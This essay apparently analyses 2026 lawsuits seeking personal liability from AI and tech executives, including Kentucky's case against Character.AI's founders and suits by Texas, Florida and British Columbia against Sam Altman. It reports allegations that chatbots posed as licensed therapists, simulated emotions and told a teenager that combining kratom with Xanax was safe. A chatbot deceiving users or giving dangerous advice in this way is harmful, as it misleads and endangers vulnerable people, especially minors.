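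A buyer that acquires assets under a free-and-clear order must still obey the law. In GM's bankruptcy, Judge Robert Gerber ruled in 2009 that the buyer would not inherit the old company's environmental debts but would have to obey environmental law from the day it acquired the property. The *Elliott* court later similarly held that the sale order did not cover claims based on the new company's own wrongdoing.

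If a chatbot tells a Kentucky teenager in January 2027 that it is a licensed therapist, Coleman can therefore sue Smirks and Pangs over that reply. He could also sue if the buyer promised parents a safe app while ignoring reports of harm. The states could not use the November contract to enforce the buyer's assurance that it will maintain high standards, but that assurance could become evidence of deception if the buyer repeated it to users and failed to maintain those standards.

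Kentucky would have an easier case on penalties than it has against the founders. The counting rule from April 2026 would apply from the buyer's first day, so each misled consumer could count as a separate violation. At $2,000 per violation, misleading 12,350 consumers could bring a penalty of $24.7 million, the amount the buyer offered in cash, though a judge could set a much lower one.

Coleman could also use the Consumer Data Protection Act more easily against the buyer, because he could give it the required 30 days' notice before suing. The act would still apply only if the buyer handled enough Kentuckians' data.

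The hardest dispute could be over the AI models. Smirks and Pangs might argue that any misuse of children's chats in training happened before it owned the models. Coleman could answer that the buyer is profiting from the misuse now. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of remedies in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. But Everalbum had trained those models itself. Requiring an innocent buyer to delete Character.AI's models would be harsher and would destroy much of what Smirks and Pangs paid for.

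### What the sale orders could mean for the founders

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* says Disney's proposed sale order would approve the "releases" and "waivers" in its agreements with the company. A release is a promise to give up legal claims against someone. News coverage of the sale does not mention a release for Shazeer or De Freitas. The protection in the other contract applies to Smirks and Pangs's own liability for earlier chats, so it would not help the two founders, who left the company in 2024.

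The company can give up only its own claims, and Kentucky's right to seek penalties from the founders belongs to the state. Since the Supreme Court's *Purdue* decision prevents a bankruptcy plan from releasing the founders without Kentucky's consent, a judge would have little reason to release them through a sale order, on which creditors do not vote. The more realistic danger is a loosely worded order that bars everyone from suing over the app's past operation, which the founders might try to rely on. Coleman could prevent that by asking for a sentence in the order that preserves his case against both men.

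The company's announcement does not identify the "certain Company claims" that Disney would buy. A buyer sometimes acquires claims against businesses and employees it wants to work with so that nobody else can sue them. That would fit Disney's plan to hire staff.

If the claims include the company's rights against former executives, Disney could sue Shazeer and De Freitas for harming the company, for example through the Google deal. If Disney chose not to sue, other creditors would lose that possible source of money. Coleman's veil-piercing argument might go to Disney with those claims, but Disney could not buy his claim that each founder personally broke Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act.

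## Other government suits against technology executives

At least four governments sued AI executives personally in 2026. Kentucky sued Shazeer and De Freitas in January. Florida, British Columbia and Texas later sued Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Four suits, three of them against Altman, are too few to show that such suits are becoming common. No court has yet decided whether any of the three men is liable.

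### Texas against OpenAI and Altman

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued several OpenAI companies and Altman on October 23, 2026, in a state court in Collin County. He makes two claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, he alleges that the defendants failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, falsely presented it as safe and reliable, and let it simulate human emotions. Under the SCOPE Act, a Texas law on children's safety online, he alleges that the free version has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. He also says OpenAI does not check whether someone claiming to be a child's parent is one.

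*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) describes Paxton's attempt to hold Altman personally liable as unusual. News coverage of the petition reports almost nothing that Altman did himself. It focuses on the petition's opening quotation, Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but would produce great companies first. He said this about seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Like Shazeer's remarks about Google, it shows a casual attitude to risk in general, but it doesn't show that he knew a particular product was harming children.

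Paxton's petition describes harm inside his own state, while Coleman's two main examples are children from Florida and Colorado. Paxton says a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with Xanax. But a death in Texas does not by itself give a Texas court power over Altman, who lives in California.

Paxton asks for up to $10,000 per violation of the deceptive-practices law, five times Kentucky's maximum, along with disgorgement, attorneys' fees and both temporary and permanent injunctions. He wants the court to keep minors in Texas off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing a new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed its safeguards.

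These terms are much clearer than the ones Coleman requested, so OpenAI could not easily call them vague. It could argue that they are excessive, because a ban on minors would also stop harmless uses. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

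An OpenAI spokesperson told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks. The spokesperson also said OpenAI wanted to work with Texas and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." The statement did not address Altman's personal liability.

Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot, was funding Paxton's campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Paxton's choice of defendant is therefore a poor guide to what other attorneys general will do, though this does not make his allegations false.

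### Florida's allegations about Altman's decisions

Much of the Texas case resembles one that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed on June 1, 2026. Both states accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users," and the same private lawyer, Ashley Keller, represents both. The suits therefore seem to reflect a shared legal strategy more than independent decisions to sue an executive.

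Uthmeier makes ten claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), nine of them against Altman as well as the company. He alleges that Altman

- personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production,
- told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them,
- said in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety review of a new model unnecessary, which puzzled the company's general counsel, and
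- overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o in 2024.

The last allegation is the most useful to Florida. Uthmeier says OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google released a competing model, and cut months of testing to one week. He also says several people in the cases he describes, including Adam Raine, who died in 2025, used GPT-4o. If he can prove all this, he can connect one decision by Altman to one model and to particular victims. Coleman alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas wrote much of the code for Character.AI's model, but he does not identify a safety warning that either man rejected.

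Uthmeier still needs better evidence. He makes all his allegations "upon information and belief," except those about public statements, and he draws heavily on a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Right after alleging that Altman overruled the safety staff, he quotes an employee who complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The quotation supports the claim of rushed testing but does not mention Altman. The complaint also covers Altman's earlier businesses and his brief removal by OpenAI's board in 2023. Those passages might make a jury distrust him, but they do not show that he deceived consumers in Florida.

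Altman could raise the same objection to jurisdiction as Character.AI's founders. *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) was a negligence suit over an assault at a Florida 7-Eleven. The Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts lacked jurisdiction over the president of the company behind the chain, because he had acted only as a corporate officer outside the state. The court recognized an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Uthmeier brings his fraud claim only against OpenAI, so he would probably have to rely on his deceptive-practices claims to fit Altman into that exception.

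A federal judge sent the Florida case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier had disclaimed all federal claims while citing federal privacy law as a standard. Coleman did the same in Kentucky, so the ruling suggests that his complaint would also withstand an attempt to move it to federal court.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Naming Altman would have a practical use because he still runs the company and could be held in contempt if it ignored the order, whereas Shazeer and De Freitas can no longer change Character.AI.

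### British Columbia's suit

British Columbia makes the most specific allegation about what Altman knew. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence. The province alleges that members of the team recommended telling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

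The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* for this account, so it too would need testimony or internal records, which it may have trouble getting without a court order. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

The province sued in federal court in San Francisco on September 21. Altman lives in California, so he has little basis for objecting to jurisdiction there, as he could in Florida or Texas. The province mainly wants compensation for costs such as a new school and mental health care, so it avoids the difficulty Coleman would face if he asked a California court to impose Kentucky's penalties.

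### Governments that pursued only companies

Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana separately sued OpenAI on October 14. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). News reports mention no individual defendants, so the states apparently saw no need to sue Altman in order to seek sweeping changes.

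Investigators have also focused on companies. The Next Web (2026) reported that forty-two attorneys general opened an inquiry into OpenAI in June and that New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bot Mutiny.

Alabama's investigation is not a case against an executive, although its August announcement was headlined *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The attorney general addressed the demand for documents, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), to OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Neither document is a court claim that Altman broke a law.

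### Two failed attempts to sue Mark Zuckerberg

Families suing over social media harm tried to hold Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally liable in 25 cases in a federal court in California. They argued at first that he had a duty to disclose the dangers of Facebook and Instagram because the public saw him as the company's trusted voice. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in April 2024 because she thought accepting it would create the same duty for anyone the public recognized.

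The families also argued that Zuckerberg was the "guiding spirit" behind Meta's concealment of the risks and had ignored internal warnings. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that theory in November 2024 because the families gave too little detail about what he had done. She wrote that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient." The claims against Meta continued.

Her reasoning does not bind a Kentucky judge, but one who followed it could rule against Coleman, especially on the claims against De Freitas, because Coleman quotes no public statement by him.

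New Mexico also named Zuckerberg when it sued Meta in December 2023. His lawyers argued that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over him, and in May 2024 Judge Bryan Biedscheid dropped him from the case but kept Meta in it. This is the closest precedent for Shazeer and De Freitas, because a state used its own consumer law against an executive who lived elsewhere and ran a nationwide service.

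New Mexico won its $375 million verdict against Meta without Zuckerberg as a defendant. Levy describes an $18 billion settlement that nearly every other state reached with Meta in August 2026, also without a judgment against him. Meta could afford to pay, but Character Technologies probably cannot pay a large penalty, so Kentucky has more reason to keep its individual defendants.

### The Drizly and Amazon cases

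The Federal Trade Commission had more success with James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the alcohol delivery service Drizly. In 2020, a hacker stole information about roughly 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that a 2018 security incident had alerted Rellas to the company's weaknesses. It also said he had hired senior executives for other work but put no senior executive in charge of data security.

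Rellas accepted an order that the FTC finalized in January 2023. It required him to set up a security program at any future company that collected information from more than 25,000 people, if he was its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. It did not require him to pay anything.

The Drizly order suggests a more useful remedy than the one Coleman requested against the founders. A court could require Shazeer or De Freitas to test safeguards and check ages if either ever ran another companion chatbot company, which would have some effect even though both have left Character.AI. But Rellas agreed to his order, so the case does not show that a judge would impose one on an executive who contested it.

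The FTC's case against Amazon went much further in court. The agency sued the company in June 2023, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. That September the FTC added three executives as defendants: Neil Lindsay, Jamil Ghani and Russell Grandinetti. The FTC alleged that they had led or overseen the program, and that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have made enrollment and cancellation clearer.

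Shortly before the September 2025 trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved. Amazon settled during the first week of the trial for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The settlement order also covered Lindsay and Ghani, but Amazon paid the money. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and no jury decided what either man had done.

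Lindsay had moved to Amazon's health business by the time the FTC sued, but he still faced claims over his earlier work on Prime. This helps Coleman answer the argument that Shazeer and De Freitas have left Character.AI. Lindsay's case still differs from theirs because it concerned a program he had managed, while several of Coleman's transcripts come from the year after the founders left.

### Why some of these claims got further than others

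Zuckerberg had at least as much power over Meta as Lindsay and Ghani had over Amazon, so seniority does not explain why the claims against him were dismissed and those against them were not. Lindsay and Ghani were closer to the decisions in dispute. The FTC had also collected internal documents before Chun ruled, while Gonzalez Rogers was deciding whether the families had alleged enough to continue.

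Under the FTC's test, authority to control an unlawful practice can be enough for an order, while the families' claims required Zuckerberg to have participated more directly. A Kentucky court could choose either approach.

Jurisdiction was less of a problem in the Amazon case because the FTC sued in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. When a state sues a California executive in its own courts, he can also argue that those courts lack jurisdiction over him, even if the state has strong evidence of wrongdoing.

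| Case | Individual and role | In office when sued? | Main personal acts alleged | Relief sought | Result for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2026 | Shazeer and De Freitas, founders of Character.AI | No | Designed and released the app; Shazeer promoted it | Penalties, disgorgement, injunction | No reported ruling |
| Florida, 2026 | Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Overruled safety staff on GPT-4o | Penalties, damages, injunction | Pending in state court |
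| British Columbia, 2026 | Altman | Yes | Overruled staff who wanted to call the police | Damages, court-ordered changes | Pending |
| Texas, 2026 | Altman | Yes | Few reported beyond public remarks | Penalties, disgorgement, injunction | Pending |
| Families against Meta | Zuckerberg, chief executive | Yes | Directed the concealment of risks | Damages | Dismissed for lack of detail, 2024 |
| New Mexico, 2023 | Zuckerberg | Yes | Set Meta's policies | Penalties, injunction | Dropped after a jurisdiction objection, 2024 |
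| FTC and Drizly | Rellas, chief executive | Yes | Neglected security after a warning | Conduct order | Accepted the order, 2023 |
| FTC and Amazon | Lindsay and Ghani, Prime executives | Ghani yes; Lindsay in another Amazon job | Oversaw enrollment and cancellation | Money, injunction | Settled during trial, 2025 |

If proven, British Columbia's allegation would probably be the most useful to a judge, because it includes a specific warning and a decision to ignore it. Kentucky's suit has more detail about the founders' technical work than Texas's reportedly has about Altman's. But Coleman would strengthen his case more by finding one rejected safety warning from before August 2024 than by adding more examples of the founders' control.

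### Whether personal liability deters executives

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, made an influential argument for personal liability in a 1984 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls*. Penalizing a company is often enough, because it gives the company a reason to control its managers. But this stops working when the company has too little money to pay. A founder who expects the company to collapse before a penalty arrives has little to fear from a law that applies only to the company.

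Character Technologies fits that description better than OpenAI, Meta or Amazon does. Any promises it made to reimburse the founders are also worth little now. But Kraakman also recognized that managers who fear personal liability may demand more insurance or higher pay, or avoid risks worth taking.

The $6,000 maximum for the three public assurances from the founders' time at Character.AI would not deter anyone as rich as Shazeer, so Kraakman's argument supports Kentucky's suit only if a court orders much more.

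The FTC's commissioners had a similar argument over Drizly. Christine Wilson supported the case against the company but objected to naming Rellas because she thought the agency was replacing a chief executive's judgment about priorities with its own. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya replied that running a big company does not excuse a leader from giving legal duties proper attention.

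Khan and Bedoya have the better argument when an executive has received a clear warning, as the FTC alleged Rellas had. Wilson's concern is stronger when regulators look back at a general decision to launch quickly. Coleman's evidence against Shazeer is closer to the second situation, at least until Coleman produces records of warnings about Character.AI itself.

### Blaming inventors for what others do later

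Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of powerful AI models. She argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model and that the bill would unfairly punish them for other people's misuse. She was writing about developers in general, not the personal liability of company officers, but Shazeer and De Freitas could make much the same argument about what happened at Character.AI after they left.

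State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted a version that moved responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million retraining someone else's model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the idea behind the rule is still sensible. The original developer should answer for the product as released, and whoever substantially changes it should answer for the changes.

That principle would protect Character.AI's founders from many claims about the 2025 chats, but not from claims about an unsafe design in 2023.

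### Suing executives to get a better settlement

A government can also name an executive because the company may pay more to protect him. Meta shareholders, including California's teachers' pension fund, alleged that the company's directors overpaid in its $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019 to keep Zuckerberg from being named as a defendant. The directors denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled in July 2025, early in the trial, so the court never ruled on the allegation.

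Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who voted against the 2019 deal, thought by contrast that the agency had let Zuckerberg and other executives off too easily and should have investigated their role more thoroughly. The commissioners in the majority replied that the settlement won more than the FTC could expect from a trial. They added that Zuckerberg would have to certify regularly that the company was complying, and could face penalties for a false certification.

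Coleman has less to gain from this kind of pressure than he did in January, because the bankrupt company has no spare money to settle claims against its former leaders. He could still use the idea of certification in a settlement with the app's new owner. The new owner's chief executive would then have to check the safeguards personally and would be answerable for a false report, but not for anything Shazeer or De Freitas did.
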